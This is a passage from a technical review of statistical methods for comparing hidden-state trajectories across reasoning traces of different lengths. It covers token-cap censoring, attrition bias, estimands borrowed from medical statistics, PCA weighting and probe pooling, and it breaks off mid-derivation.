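# Statistical methods for comparing activation trajectories across reasoning traces of different lengths

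## Reasoning traces, internal trajectories and why their lengths differ

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate work before it gives an answer. For each piece of text it writes, the model computes long lists of internal numbers, which researchers record to study how the computation unfolds. The record for one answer forms a path, or trajectory, from the start of the reasoning to its end. Researchers compare the trajectories of right and wrong answers, or of two different models.

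The paths are awkward to compare because they differ in length, and some stop only because the experimenter set a limit. Statisticians faced similar problems long before language models existed. Functional data analysis treats a whole curve as one observation, time-series alignment matches events that happen at different times, and survival analysis handles durations when observation may stop before the event occurs. Nearly all the evidence on language models dates from 2025 and 2026.

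### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces one token at a time, and to choose each one it passes all the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector (a list of numbers) per token and puts out a revised one. The vector that leaves layer $\ell$ at token $t$ is the hidden state, or activation, $h_t^{(\ell)}$. Its length, $d$, is fixed for a given model. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, recorded hidden states from eleven open models with 28 to 64 layers and $d$ between 3,584 and 5,120.

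People can rarely interpret one of those numbers on its own, so researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property, such as whether the final answer was right, from the activation vector. They train it on labeled activations from many answers. The simplest probe is a weighted sum, $s_t = w \cdot h_t + b$, and its output is the probe score. Computing the score at every token reduces a path through thousands of dimensions to one curve.

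Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, trained probes to distinguish correct from incorrect answers using last-token activations of neurons inside the layers of two Qwen3 models solving competition mathematics. The probes performed modestly, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.76. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

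### From one trace to a dataset

The trace is the text a model generates while reasoning. *Tracing the Traces* (Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual order: the question, a marker that opens the reasoning, the trace, a marker that closes it, and the final answer.

Ordinary instruction-tuned models produce no such markers, so the analyst has to decide where their reasoning stops. Gjølbye and colleagues cut the output at the first sign of an answer, which was the first block of code in programming problems and the first boxed result in mathematics, and kept the whole output if they found neither. The length of an ordinary model's trace therefore depends partly on the analyst's rule. When Gjølbye and colleagues varied the rule, the correlations between trajectory shape and problem difficulty changed by an average of 0.009 for reasoning models and 0.090 for ordinary ones.

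A trace of $T$ tokens from a model with $L$ layers and $d$ dimensions per layer produces $T \times L \times d$ numbers. For 4,000 tokens, 64 layers and 5,120 dimensions, that is about 1.3 billion numbers, or 2.6 gigabytes at two bytes each. Few researchers save all of them. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) describes generating the text first, then running the finished text through the model again and saving only the last layer. Gjølbye and colleagues saved states during generation, at five layers and every tenth token, which would reduce the 4,000-token trace to about 10 million numbers.

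A study then stacks these tables. The archive from Gjølbye and colleagues has five indices: problem, model, run, layer and token. Each run samples a new trace for the same problem, and the traces can differ because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. The archive covers 1,500 problems in programming, mathematics and logic, with five runs of each of eleven models on every problem. This gives 82,500 traces, which take up about 3 terabytes.

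Four of the five indices are easy to handle. Every problem has the same planned runs, and every run has the same five sampled layers. But the token index stops at a different place in every trace. In a spreadsheet with one row per trace and one column per token, a trace that ended at token 1,400 would have no entry in column 3,000.

### The two ways a trace stops

A reasoning trace ends naturally when the model generates the closing marker itself. *Fuel Gauge* (2026) models this as a random process in which the model generates either the closing marker or something else at each step. The length of the trace is the step at which the closing marker first appears, so length is an outcome of the run, as the answer is.

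The other way a trace can stop is by reaching the token cap, a limit on generation that the experimenter sets in advance. The analyst then knows only that the trace's natural length exceeds the cap, which statisticians call censoring.

Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, give an example with one model and one question, the least odd prime factor of $2019^8 + 1$. One response reached the right answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. A second got a remainder wrong, rejected 97 because of it, and settled on 353 after 3,032 tokens. A third was testing small primes one by one and had got as far as 43 when it ran into the cap at 4,096. Nobody can say whether it would have been right. (These counts cover whole responses, with the models' thinking mode switched off, so they are short by the standards of reasoning models.)

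The share of traces that hit the cap varies widely between experiments. The table compares the counts from Jiang and colleagues with those in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) and *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026). MATH is a benchmark of competition problems, and MATH-500 is a subset of it. AIME is a harder American school competition.

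| Source | Questions and models | Cap (tokens) | Traces that hit the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* | 50 MATH-500 problems, one distilled reasoning model | 600 | 58% |
| *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* | the same 50 problems and model | 4,096 | 22% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 1,387 MATH questions, ten models, thinking mode off | 4,096 | 0.2% to 9.7%, by model |
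| *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* | MATH-500, eight models | 32,768 | under 1% |
| *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* | AIME, four reasoning models | 32,768 | 6.8% to 11.4% |

Fifty problems is a small sample, so the first two percentages are rough. On the same kind of question, a cap of 4,096 tokens cuts off very few traces from some models but about a fifth of the traces from another. Some AIME traces don't finish even within 32,768 tokens.

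A model's average trace length is a poor predictor of how often it will hit the token limit. *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025) reports that, on preference questions with a limit of 8,192 tokens, GPT-oss ran out of tokens more often than Qwen3-Thinking, even though it used far fewer on average. GPT-oss's trace lengths varied much more, and it sometimes got stuck in loops.

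The cap also makes the label "incorrect" ambiguous. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports 99.0% accuracy for samples that ended naturally within 512 tokens and 31.8% for samples that hit the limit. Much of that gap arises because the limit can interrupt a sample before it states an answer. If an analyst counts unfinished traces as incorrect, the makeup of that group can differ considerably between models. Jiang and colleagues counted 3,484 wrong answers and 92 cap hits for Qwen2.5 7B, but 285 wrong answers and 1,350 cap hits for Qwen3.5 9B. Interruptions therefore account for most of the second model's failures but very few of the first's.

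### Why length is not incidental

Trace length is related to nearly everything a researcher might want to compare. If lengths varied at random, analysts would lose some precision at late tokens, where fewer traces remain, but little else.

Models produce longer reasoning traces on harder problems. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) shows this across the difficulty levels of MATH-500, and also finds that incorrect answers have longer traces than correct ones on three datasets. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), incorrect responses on MATH averaged more than 6,000 tokens, while correct ones averaged fewer than 3,000.

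Hard questions produce both long traces and wrong answers, but difficulty does not fully explain the link between length and error. *ShorterBetter* (2025) took 150 problems, drew ten responses to each from two distilled models, and kept only problems with both right and wrong responses. Within the same problem, incorrect responses were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens in one model and 5,910 in the other. This comparison does not establish whether the extra length causes errors or whether a run that has already gone wrong takes longer to finish.

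The cap can also inflate such gaps. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) separates three outcomes on counting tasks that exceed what the models can reliably count. The median correct trace used about 2,100 reasoning tokens, the median trace with a wrong number used about 2,700, and the median trace with no number used about 6,400. Nearly all the traces with no number ended at the cap. Combining them with the wrong-number traces as "wrong" turns a difference of about 600 tokens into a much larger one.

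Response length also differs between models answering the same questions. In the data from Jiang and colleagues, mean length ranges from 532 tokens for Qwen2.5 14B to 1,229 for Qwen3.5 9B. These means understate how long the responses would be without a cap, because each capped response counts as 4,096 tokens.

Trace length also varies by chance. The three responses about $2019^8 + 1$ came from the same model under the same settings. The amount of variation between repeated samples seems to depend on the model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) concludes that DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled version may produce a short trace on one sample and a long one on the next, while for QwQ and Qwen3 length is more a fixed tendency of the model. A long trace from QwQ or Qwen3 therefore carries less information about the problem.

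### What researchers compare, and how they cope with unequal lengths

Most trajectory studies make one of a few comparisons. The most common is between correct and incorrect traces. Vilas and colleagues generated five traces per problem and tested whether they could distinguish the two groups using summaries of the hidden states. Dong and colleagues paired each correct trace with an incorrect one on the same question. Other studies compare easy problems with hard ones, or a reasoning-trained model with an ordinary counterpart. Gjølbye and colleagues made both of these comparisons. They estimated difficulty from the success rates of 32 models and matched six reasoning models to instruction-tuned baselines.

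All of these comparisons are between groups whose traces differ in length, so a method that is sensitive to length can produce an apparent difference in "internal dynamics" when the traces differ only in length.

There are three common ways to compare traces of different lengths. The first uses absolute position, comparing token 500 with token 500. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) do this in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, where they plot a reasoning-related feature whose activity peaks early in decoding and then decays. The second uses the fraction of the trace, so the halfway point of a short trace is compared with the halfway point of a long one. Furuya and Tanimura (2026) draw heatmaps of correct minus incorrect traces on such an axis in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*. The third drops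 the time axis and reduces each trace to one number. For example, Gjølbye and colleagues compute directness, which is the straight-line distance from the first hidden state to the last divided by the length of the path between them.

None of these removes the problem of length. It is most visible with absolute position, because the number of traces falls as the token count rises. This attrition is severe in long reasoning. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, sampled 100 traces from Qwen3-8B on each of 60 AIME problems and measured length in words. On the 2024 problems, 49.9% of the outputs ran past 8,000 words, 29.9% past 12,000 and 13.0% past 16,000. Accuracy among the outputs within the limit was 71.9% at 8,000 words, rose to 82.9% at 10,000, and fell back to 76.4% at 16,000. The choice of cutoff therefore affects both which traces are in the sample and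 how accurate they are.

Suppose 100 traces start at token 1, 70 on easy questions and 30 on hard ones. At the distilled model's rates in the table, 58 are still running at token 600 and about 22 at token 4,000. Suppose those 22 consist of 4 on easy questions and 18 on hard ones. The split is invented, but its direction follows from the fact that hard questions tend to draw longer traces. The share of hard questions rises from 30% at the start to 82% at token 4,000. Because the mix changes, the average score at each token can rise or fall even if the score within every trace stays flat.

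## Choosing the question: which clock, which traces, which quantity

Because of attrition, the average score over the traces still running can rise even if the score rises in no individual trace. To avoid ambiguity in claims like "the score rose", statisticians state an estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate, before they choose a method. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the estimand from the estimator (the method of calculation) and the estimate (the resulting number).

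In clinical trials, an estimand specifies the patients, the treatments, the outcome, how to summarize it, and how to handle events such as death. For trajectories, the analyst has to choose the clock, the traces to include, the feature to compare (level, shape or timing), and whether to weight each trace or each question equally.

### A running example

Suppose a researcher generates 100 traces in each of two conditions, A and B, such as two prompts or two versions of a model. In each condition, 50 traces answer easy questions and have a baseline score of 0.2, and 50 answer hard questions and have a baseline score of 0.6. Every score is 0.3 above its baseline for the first 200 tokens and equal to it afterward.

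The conditions differ only in when the traces end. In A, 40 easy and 10 hard traces end at token 1,000, compared with 10 easy and 10 hard traces in B. All the others end at token 2,000, and every trace ends naturally.

| Tokens | Running in A | Still-running mean in A | Running in B | Still-running mean in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 200 | 100 | 0.70 | 100 | 0.70 |
| 201 to 1,000 | 100 | 0.40 | 100 | 0.40 |
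| 1,001 to 2,000 | 50 | 0.52 | 80 | 0.40 |

On a plot, the two curves would coincide for a thousand tokens and then separate, with A jumping by 0.12. No trace changed after token 200. A jumps because it lost mostly easy traces at token 1,000, so 40 of its 50 remaining traces are hard. If the score measured uncertainty, a reader might wrongly conclude that condition A makes the model less certain late in its reasoning.

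The size of the jump follows from simple arithmetic. Let $m$ be the mean just before some traces end, $p$ the share that end, $e$ the mean of those that end and $r$ the mean of those that remain. The old mean is a weighted average of the two groups, $m = pe + (1-p)r$. Solving for $r$ and subtracting $m$ gives

$$r - m = \frac{p\,(m - e)}{1 - p}.$$

In A, $p = 0.5$, $m = 0.4$ and $e = (40 \times 0.2 + 10 \times 0.6)/50 = 0.28$, so the mean shifts by 0.12. In B, the traces that end also average 0.4, so the mean doesn't change even though a fifth of the traces have ended. Attrition changes the mean of the still-running traces only if the traces that end have a different mean from the group they leave.

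Real traces end at many different tokens, and their scores also change along the way. The continuous version covers both:

$$\frac{d\,m(t)}{dt} = \text{average slope within running traces} + h(t)\,\big(m(t) - e(t)\big).$$

Here $m(t)$ is the mean score of all running traces, $e(t)$ is the mean score of those ending at that moment, and $h(t)$ is the hazard, the rate at which running traces end, which survival analysis methods can estimate. Suppose one in 2,000 running traces ends at each token, with $m(t) = 0.40$ and $e(t) = 0.28$. The mean of the traces still running then rises by $0.0005 \times 0.12 = 0.00006$ per token, or 0.06 per thousand tokens if the gap persists, even though no individual trace's score changes.

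*Attrition in heterogeneous cohorts* (Vaupel and Zhang, 2010) uses a more general result that Vaupel and Canudas-Romo proved in 2002 for populations whose makeup changes over time. The change in an average equals the average change plus the covariance, across member types, between a type's value and the relative growth of its share of the population. When members can only leave, a type's share grows at the population's average hazard minus the type's own hazard. Substituting that into the covariance gives the second term above. Vaupel and Zhang trace the idea to George Price's 1970 work on genetic selection.

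In one of their examples, half of a group of childless women are married. The rate of first births is 0.5 for married women and 0.1 for unmarried women, and both rates are rising by 0.02 a year. The rate for the whole group is still falling by 0.02 a year, because married women leave the group faster.

### Clock, traces, feature and weight

The clock determines which moments in two traces an analyst treats as equivalent. *From Stories to Features* (2026) uses the fraction of the trace completed, dividing Qwen3-8B's traces on 698 science and mathematics questions into 50 intervals. Correct and incorrect traces started with similar readings on two uncertainty-related features, and the correct ones shifted sharply toward confidence near the end. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) counts backward from the end and finds that windows nearer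 the end generally separate correct from incorrect answers better. Both clocks align the ends of the traces. If tokens were counted from the start, the same late shift might fall at token 900 in one trace and token 9,000 in another, and averaging across traces would blur it.

*Why2Speak* (2026), which probed 196 items at a quarter, half and three quarters of the reasoning and at its end, cautions that equal fractions correspond to different absolute depths. An analyst also needs the final length to compute a fraction or a distance from the end, so neither clock works for a monitor that must act while the model is still writing. Step numbers are available during generation, but He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* that "Step 2" can be setup in one solution and the main calculation in another.

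Which traces to include matters at least as much. He and colleagues sampled 32 traces per question from each of four models and tested probes that predict whether the final answer will be right. They scored each probe twice, once on traces from all questions together and once by comparing only traces from the same question. The averages over the four models were:

| Benchmark | AUROC across questions | AUROC within questions |
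|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| MATH | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| A logical deduction task | 0.72 | 0.52 |

Since an AUROC of 0.5 is chance, most of the apparent skill came from information about the question, such as its difficulty. (One model was an exception on GSM8K, where its AUROC fell only from 0.63 to 0.62.) The across-question figure is still valid for deciding which answers in a mixed batch to trust, but choosing among several attempts at one problem requires the within-question figure. The within-question figure excludes questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, because they contribute no pairs of correct and incorrect attempts.

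The feature may be a level, a shape or a time. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) extracts several features from each probe curve, including the mean, maximum, last value, variance and slope. In the running example, easy and hard traces differ in level by 0.4 but have the same shape (a single drop of 0.3) and the same timing (the drop comes at token 200). Comparing their means would therefore show a large difference, while comparing when the score drops would show none.

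Weighting is easy to overlook because software usually sets it by default. Suppose the 50 easy traces in A are repeated samples from one question and the 50 hard ones are from another. If each trace has equal weight, the mean of the traces still running after token 1,000 is 0.52. If the analyst averages within each question first and then across the two questions, the mean is 0.40, as it was before. Averaging by question protects against the shift only while every question still has a running trace.

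Medical researchers face the same choice when they randomize whole hospitals. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* distinguishes the average effect across participants from the average across clusters, which can differ when outcomes or treatment effects depend on cluster size. In the data that *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* analyzes, weighting participants equally gives an odds ratio of 1.65 (p = 0.04), while weighting clusters equally gives 1.38 (p = 0.17). Only the first result is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

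In a language-model study, the question is the cluster. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi have exactly 100 traces for every question, so their overall accuracy is the same under either weighting. Splitting the traces by outcome removes this balance, because a question with 90 wrong traces contributes 90 to the incorrect group and 10 to the correct one.

Pooling all tokens weights each trace in proportion to its length. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles and noticed that traces with more backtracking supplied more positions to their probes. They repeated the analysis using only traces with at most eight backtracks and got very similar results, so the imbalance had little effect there. It has a larger effect in the running example, where the mean over all tokens is 0.48 in A and 0.43 in B, while averaging within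 each trace first gives 0.445 and 0.436.

### Three reasons for an empty cell

At token 1,500, half of the traces in condition A have no score. How an analyst can reasonably handle these missing scores depends on why they are missing, which the blank cells in a spreadsheet would not show.

In the running example, the trace ended naturally at token 1,000, so there is no hidden state at token 1,500 to recover. Medical statisticians call this truncation by death. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, argues that a dead patient's quality of life is undefined rather than missing, so it should not be filled in.

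A token cap creates a different kind of gap, because the model would have continued past it and produced more activations. This censoring can be extensive, though running the model with a higher cap can reduce it. When Nwadike and colleagues reproduced an earlier probing setup on AIME 2025 with a distilled 7-billion-parameter model, 56.7% of the traces exceeded the setup's limit of 10,000 tokens. The original study had left unfinished traces out of parts of its analysis, so conclusions from those parts apply to traces short enough to finish, which could be a minority on questions this hard.

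Sometimes a token cap is part of the system under study. If a product always stops at 4,096 tokens and the research question is how that product behaves, reaching the cap is one of the ways its traces end. The analyst would treat the cap as censoring only if the question were about reasoning without it.

The last kind of gap is ordinary missing data, where the model computed an activation but it wasn't saved, for example because a disk filled up or a recording job crashed. If the text survives, the analyst can often recompute the hidden states by running it through the model again.

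Medical datasets often contain both deaths and gaps in recording. In the Swedish twin study that motivates *Methods for handling longitudinal outcome processes truncated by dropout and death*, 24% of lung-function measurements were missing because of death and 27% because of dropout. Some standard methods treat the two alike. *Semi-Parametric Methods of Handling Missing Data in Mortal Cohorts under Non-Ignorable Missingness* warns that linear mixed-effects models, which use correlations between a subject's repeated measurements, implicitly continue the outcome after death. They estimate the average for an "immortal cohort," in which nobody dies. If applied to activations, these models would continue traces past their ends.

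### What medical statistics offers

Kurland, Johnson and colleagues (2009), in *Longitudinal Data with Follow-up Truncated by Death*, show how much an analysis can depend on how it handles deaths. They imagine four people who take a cognitive test every year from age 70 to 75, scored from 0 to 100. One stays at 90. Another falls steadily from 84 to 74. The other two decline faster, from 84 to 76 and from 65 to 35, and die before age 73.

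A model of the immortal cohort continues all four lines and gives an average of 54.5 at age 75, but only by assigning one dead person a score of minus 10, which the scale doesn't allow. Splitting the group by survival gives an average decline of 1 point a year for the survivors and 9.5 points a year for those who died. A third method fits a line to whoever is alive at each age. That line rises 0.92 points a year, although no individual improved. Kurland and Heagerty called this method "regression conditioning on being alive" in 2005.

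That last slope is the medical counterpart of the still-running mean. It is a legitimate estimand for some purposes. Kurland and colleagues suggest using it to plan dementia services, which requires knowing the condition of the people who will be alive. Similarly, an engineer deciding what scores to expect from a monitor at token 5,000 needs the distribution of scores among traces that reach that length. But the slope does not measure change within a person or a trace.

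The gap is large in real data too. One study followed 3,814 older Americans, 36% of whom died during follow-up. For people who entered the study at age 70, the expected score at age 79 was 87 among those still alive, while the immortal-cohort model gave 77.

Splitting traces by final length is the closest equivalent to splitting people by survival. It describes individual paths well, but it uses information that isn't available until the trace ends. Counting backward from death also requires knowing the date of death, so Kurland and colleagues had to exclude the 64% of participants who were still alive when the study closed. An analyst who counts tokens backward from the end of a trace must likewise exclude traces that hit the token limit, which tend to come from the hardest questions.

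Comparing two conditions raises a further problem, because the condition itself can affect who survives. Rubin imagines a drug and four kinds of patient, which statisticians call principal strata:

| Share of patients | With the drug | Without the drug | Quality of life with the drug | Quality of life without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | live | live | 900 | 700 |
| 40% | live | die | 600 | undefined |
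| 20% | die | live | undefined | 800 |
| 20% | die | die | undefined | undefined |

Only the first group has a quality of life under both treatments, and for those patients the drug adds 200 points. But a trial that compares survivors finds an average of 700 with the drug and 750 without it, so the drug appears harmful. The treated survivors include frail patients whom the drug kept alive, and the untreated survivors include fairly healthy patients whom it would have killed. Randomization doesn't prevent this, because the groups stop being comparable after treatment begins.

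The proper comparison includes only patients who would survive under either treatment, but a doctor sees each patient under only one. Without further assumptions, the data in Rubin's example are compatible with any effect from minus 200 to plus 200. Measurements taken before treatment can narrow this range if they predict who will survive.

Language model researchers have an advantage because they can run both conditions on the same question. Suppose each trace in the running example answers a different question, and the same 100 questions appear in A and B. Between 30 and 40 hard questions, and at most 10 easy ones, have traces that pass token 1,000 in both conditions. The difference in score on those questions is zero, whatever the exact overlap.

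Random sampling complicates the idea because trace length varies from run to run. A workable version keeps only questions on which nearly all sampled traces run past the chosen token in both conditions. These are mostly hard questions, and the result applies only to them. The approach also requires conditions that an experimenter can assign, such as prompts or models. An experimenter can't assign a trace to be correct, so "would survive either way" has no equivalent when comparing correct and incorrect traces.

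Another option is to summarize each completed record, for example by its average or last value, which avoids choosing a fixed token. Trial statisticians call such quantities while-alive estimands. *Doubly robust estimation of while-alive estimands in individually-randomized and cluster-randomized trials* (2026) defines one version that weights participants equally and another that weights clusters equally, so this option still requires choosing a weighting.

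An analyst can also define the outcome to include whether a trace has ended. Kurland and colleagues count the people who are both alive and healthy at each age, a number that is defined for the whole original group. The equivalent for traces is to count those still running with a score above some threshold.

Pham, Kahan and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death*, applied several of these strategies to a trial comparing two radiotherapy schedules. The estimated difference in quality of life at eight weeks ranged from −2.75 to −4.04 points, and every confidence interval included zero. The choice of strategy made little difference, plausibly because similar shares of the two groups had died by then (38% and 40%). Pham and colleagues note that comparing survivors gives a valid estimate for patients who would survive under either treatment,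 provided treatment doesn't affect who dies. The running example violates that condition, because 50% of traces in A have finished by token 1,000, compared with 20% in B.

They also doubt that "what if the patients had not died?" is a well-defined question, since it is unclear how anyone would prevent the deaths. The analogous question for a language model can be made precise, because an experimenter could block the closing marker and force the model to keep writing. The resulting activations could be measured, but they would describe the model under that intervention, and extrapolating from its ordinary traces might not predict them.

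### Research questions and the estimands they imply

The results below all come from the running example. For the second row, suppose again that all the easy traces come from one question and all the hard ones from another. For the last row, suppose that each trace answers a different question.

| Research question | Estimand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How high is the score among traces that get this far? | Mean at token 1,500 over traces still running, each trace weighted equally | 0.52 in A, 0.40 in B |
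| How high is it for a typical question? | The same mean, taken within each question first | 0.40 in both |
| Does the score change as a trace continues? | Score at token 1,500 minus score at token 500, within traces that reach 1,500 | 0 in both |
| When does the score drop? | Token at which each trace's score falls, over all traces | 200 in both |
| How high is the score over a whole attempt? | Mean over each completed trace, then over traces | 0.445 in A, 0.436 in B |
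| What is the score when reasoning finishes? | Score at the last token, over all completed traces | 0.40 in both |
| How many attempts are still running with a high score? | Share of all 100 traces that reach token 1,500 with a score above 0.5 | 40% in both |
| Does using A instead of B change the score at this point? | A minus B at token 1,500, on questions whose traces reach it in both conditions | 0 |

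The whole-trace means differ slightly because the high opening takes up a larger part of a short trace, and A has more short traces.

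## Turning activations into curves

The running example started with a ready-made score for each token. In a real study, the analyst has to compute that score from hidden states, and some common methods give long and short traces different curves even when the traces differ only in length.

### Boundaries, layers and sampling interval

After markers or a cutoff rule have settled where the reasoning begins and ends, the analyst still has to decide how to treat the prompt. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz and colleagues start accumulating their score at the first token of the prompt, then split the finished curve into a prompt part and a reasoning part. The score at the first reasoning token therefore already reflects the whole prompt, so the reasoning curves for two questions can start at different heights.

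Cutting traces to save memory can remove the text needed to compare them. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, compared pairs of conversations that differ only in the final reply. An earlier version of the study kept only the first 384 tokens of each conversation. This cut off everything that differed in 615 of 8,000 pairs, and another 34 pairs were already identical. The probe gave both conversations in each of these 649 pairs the same score, and the scoring rule counted ties as errors. Keeping the end of each conversation and giving ties half credit raised accuracy from 56.5% to 60.6%. Storing only the first 4,000 tokens of each reasoning trace would similarly lose the endings of longer traces.

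The middle layer is a common default. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses it as a compromise between early layers, which process individual tokens, and late layers, which do more task-specific work. But the best depth varies. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) trained probes to detect errors planted in earlier steps of a calculation, and the best layer was 39% of the way up one model and 64% of the way up another. Comparing two models at the same relative depth could therefore mean measuring one at its best layer and the other far from its best.

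When every layer is tried and only the best one is reported, that layer may have come out best by chance. Gjølbye and colleagues chose five evenly spaced layers in advance and reported the median. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained a small probe on every second layer over much of the network, plus a final layer that learns how to weight the probes. For Qwen3-8B this took 1.6 GPU-hours, compared with 44.8 for training a separate probe on each of the 36 layers.

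The sampling interval affects any measure of movement. Suppose path length is computed by adding up the distances between every tenth state. If the states move in a straight line, the total is the same as with every state. If they follow a random walk, the total is smaller by a factof about 3.2 (the square root of 10), and if they jitter independently around a fixed point, it is smaller by a factor of 10. Path lengths measured at different intervals are therefore not comparable, and no single factor can convert between them.

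Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, instead took the final-layer state after each sentence, which gave about 40,000 transitions from 9,800 answers. They argue that token-to-token changes mostly reflect syntax, and they report that jumps between sentences are orders of magnitude larger. The distance between the two ends of a sentence is at most the sum of the token jumps inside it, so the average sentence jump could be a hundred times the average token jump only if sentences were at least a hundred tokens long. Typical jumps could differ that much in shorter sentences if most token jumps are tiny and a few are large.

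Carson and Reisizadeh also discarded transitions below a minimum size. This removes the stretches where the state barely moves, so any later finding that reasoning advances in distinct jumps would partly reflect the filter.

### Vectors, components or a score

Keeping the full vectors loses no information, but thousands of dimensions are hard to plot or to model with a few hundred traces. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. The analyst keeps the first few directions and describes each state by its coordinates along them. Carson and Reisizadeh kept 40, which captured about 50% of the variance in their main dataset and about 87% in a second dataset of conversations containing misinformation. Directions that capture most of the variance can still miss the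 property of interest, which may lie along a direction in which the states vary little.

The usual way to fit PCA is to put every token from every trace into one table. A 4,000-token trace then counts four times as much as a 1,000-token one. Suppose half the traces have 1,000 tokens and vary along direction $u$ with a variance of 3, while the other half have 4,000 tokens and vary along direction $v$ with a variance of 1, all around the same mean. The long traces supply 80% of the rows, so the pooled variances are

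$$0.2 \times 3 = 0.6 \text{ along } u, \qquad 0.8 \times 1 = 0.8 \text{ along } v.$$

PCA ranks $v$ first. If the analyst keeps only that component, every short trace becomes a flat line, although the short traces vary more.

The remedy is to draw the same number of states from each trace, say 200 at random, and fit the components to those. The variances become 1.5 along $u$ and 0.5 along $v$, and the order reverses. The analyst can still project every token afterward, because the equal draws are needed only for the fitting. This matters when comparing correct and incorrect answers. Incorrect traces tend to be longer, so components fitted to all tokens describe them better, and correct traces can look calmer simply because more of their movement lies outside the chosen directions. (Functional principal components, which summarize whole curves, are a separate tool.)

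Researchers train a probe to find a direction that predicts a label, so the probe can capture a property that PCA would discard. But the curve then depends on how they trained the probe.

### Reading a probe at every token

Chrabąszcz and colleagues studied that dependence in seven reasoning models from three families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In their main test, probes predicted from the prompt and the reasoning whether the model's final response would be harmful. They compared probes that use only the latest token with probes that pool all the tokens so far, by averaging or taking a maximum. Each average below covers 28 combinations of model and training data.

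| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Latest token only | 72.0% |
| Average of all tokens so far | 91.3% |
| Maximum over all tokens so far | 92.5% |

The latest-token score was also very jumpy. On a scale from 0 to 1, it moved by 0.26 on average between neighboring tokens.

The performance of single-token scores depends on the probe's training data. Probes trained on responses pasted into a fixed template had an average latest-token AUROC of 53% across the seven models, compared with 88% for the maximum. For probes trained on the models' own reasoning and responses, the averages were 86% and 96%. Single tokens therefore probably perform poorly partly because the positions the probe was trained on differ from those it scores.

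The 91.3% for averaging is a corrected figure that comes from rerunning the probes in float32, a more precise number format. In the version that Chrabąszcz and colleagues first submitted, averaging performed near chance because they had run those probes in bfloat16, which has only about two or three significant digits. The probes compute one number per class, in the thousands, and decide by a difference of about 1. Neighboring bfloat16 values of that size are typically 8 or more apart, so rounding erased the difference.

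The maximum-based probe didn't have this problem because it is a different kind of classifier, a small neural network. The narrow gap between 91.3% and 92.5% therefore reflects a difference in classifiers as well as in pooling. The latest-token and averaging probes are the same kind of classifier, so the gap between them is better evidence that pooling helps.

Precision can matter in other pipelines too. When Kirin reran an evaluation with the same settings, 311 of 8,552 pairs switched sides. The suspected cause is bfloat16 rounding that varies with how the software groups inputs into batches, but Kirin did not test this. An analyst who recomputes hidden states from saved text should first check that a few traces reproduce.

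### Smoothing and correlated neighbors

A moving average over the last $w$ tokens is a simple way to smooth a noisy curve. If the noise is independent from token to token, this divides its standard deviation by $\sqrt{w}$ but also creates a correlation of $(w-1)/w$ between neighboring values, which is 0.67 for a window of 3 and 0.9 for a window of 10. Chrabąszcz and colleagues use a window of 3 before fitting one of their slopes, and one of the features they extract is the correlation between neighboring tokens. They calculate that feature from curves that are already pooled, so it partly measures the pooling.

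Neighboring scores are often correlated without any smoothing, because the model computes them from almost the same text. If the correlation between neighbors is $\rho$ and fades geometrically with distance, then $n$ tokens pin down a trace's average about as well as

$$n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.9$, a thousand tokens are worth about 53. An analyst who treats them as a thousand separate observations gets a standard error about 4.4 times too small.

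The averaging window should have the same width in tokens for every trace. A window covering 5% of the trace averages 25 tokens in a 500-token trace and 250 in a 5,000-token one. If the noise is independent across tokens, this alone would make the noise in the longer trace's curve about a third as large. A window centered on the current token also uses later tokens, so it works for describing a finished trace but not for monitoring the model as it generates.

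### How pooling builds length into a curve

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues for pooling because each activation contains some information from earlier tokens, but in compressed form, and pooling recovers signal that no single position retains. This is a good reason to pool when predicting an outcome, but the growing pool becomes a problem when the aim is to describe how a trace unfolds.

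Take the running mean $m_t$ of the scores $s_1, \dots, s_t$. Each new token changes it by

$$m_t - m_{t-1} = \frac{s_t - m_{t-1}}{t},$$

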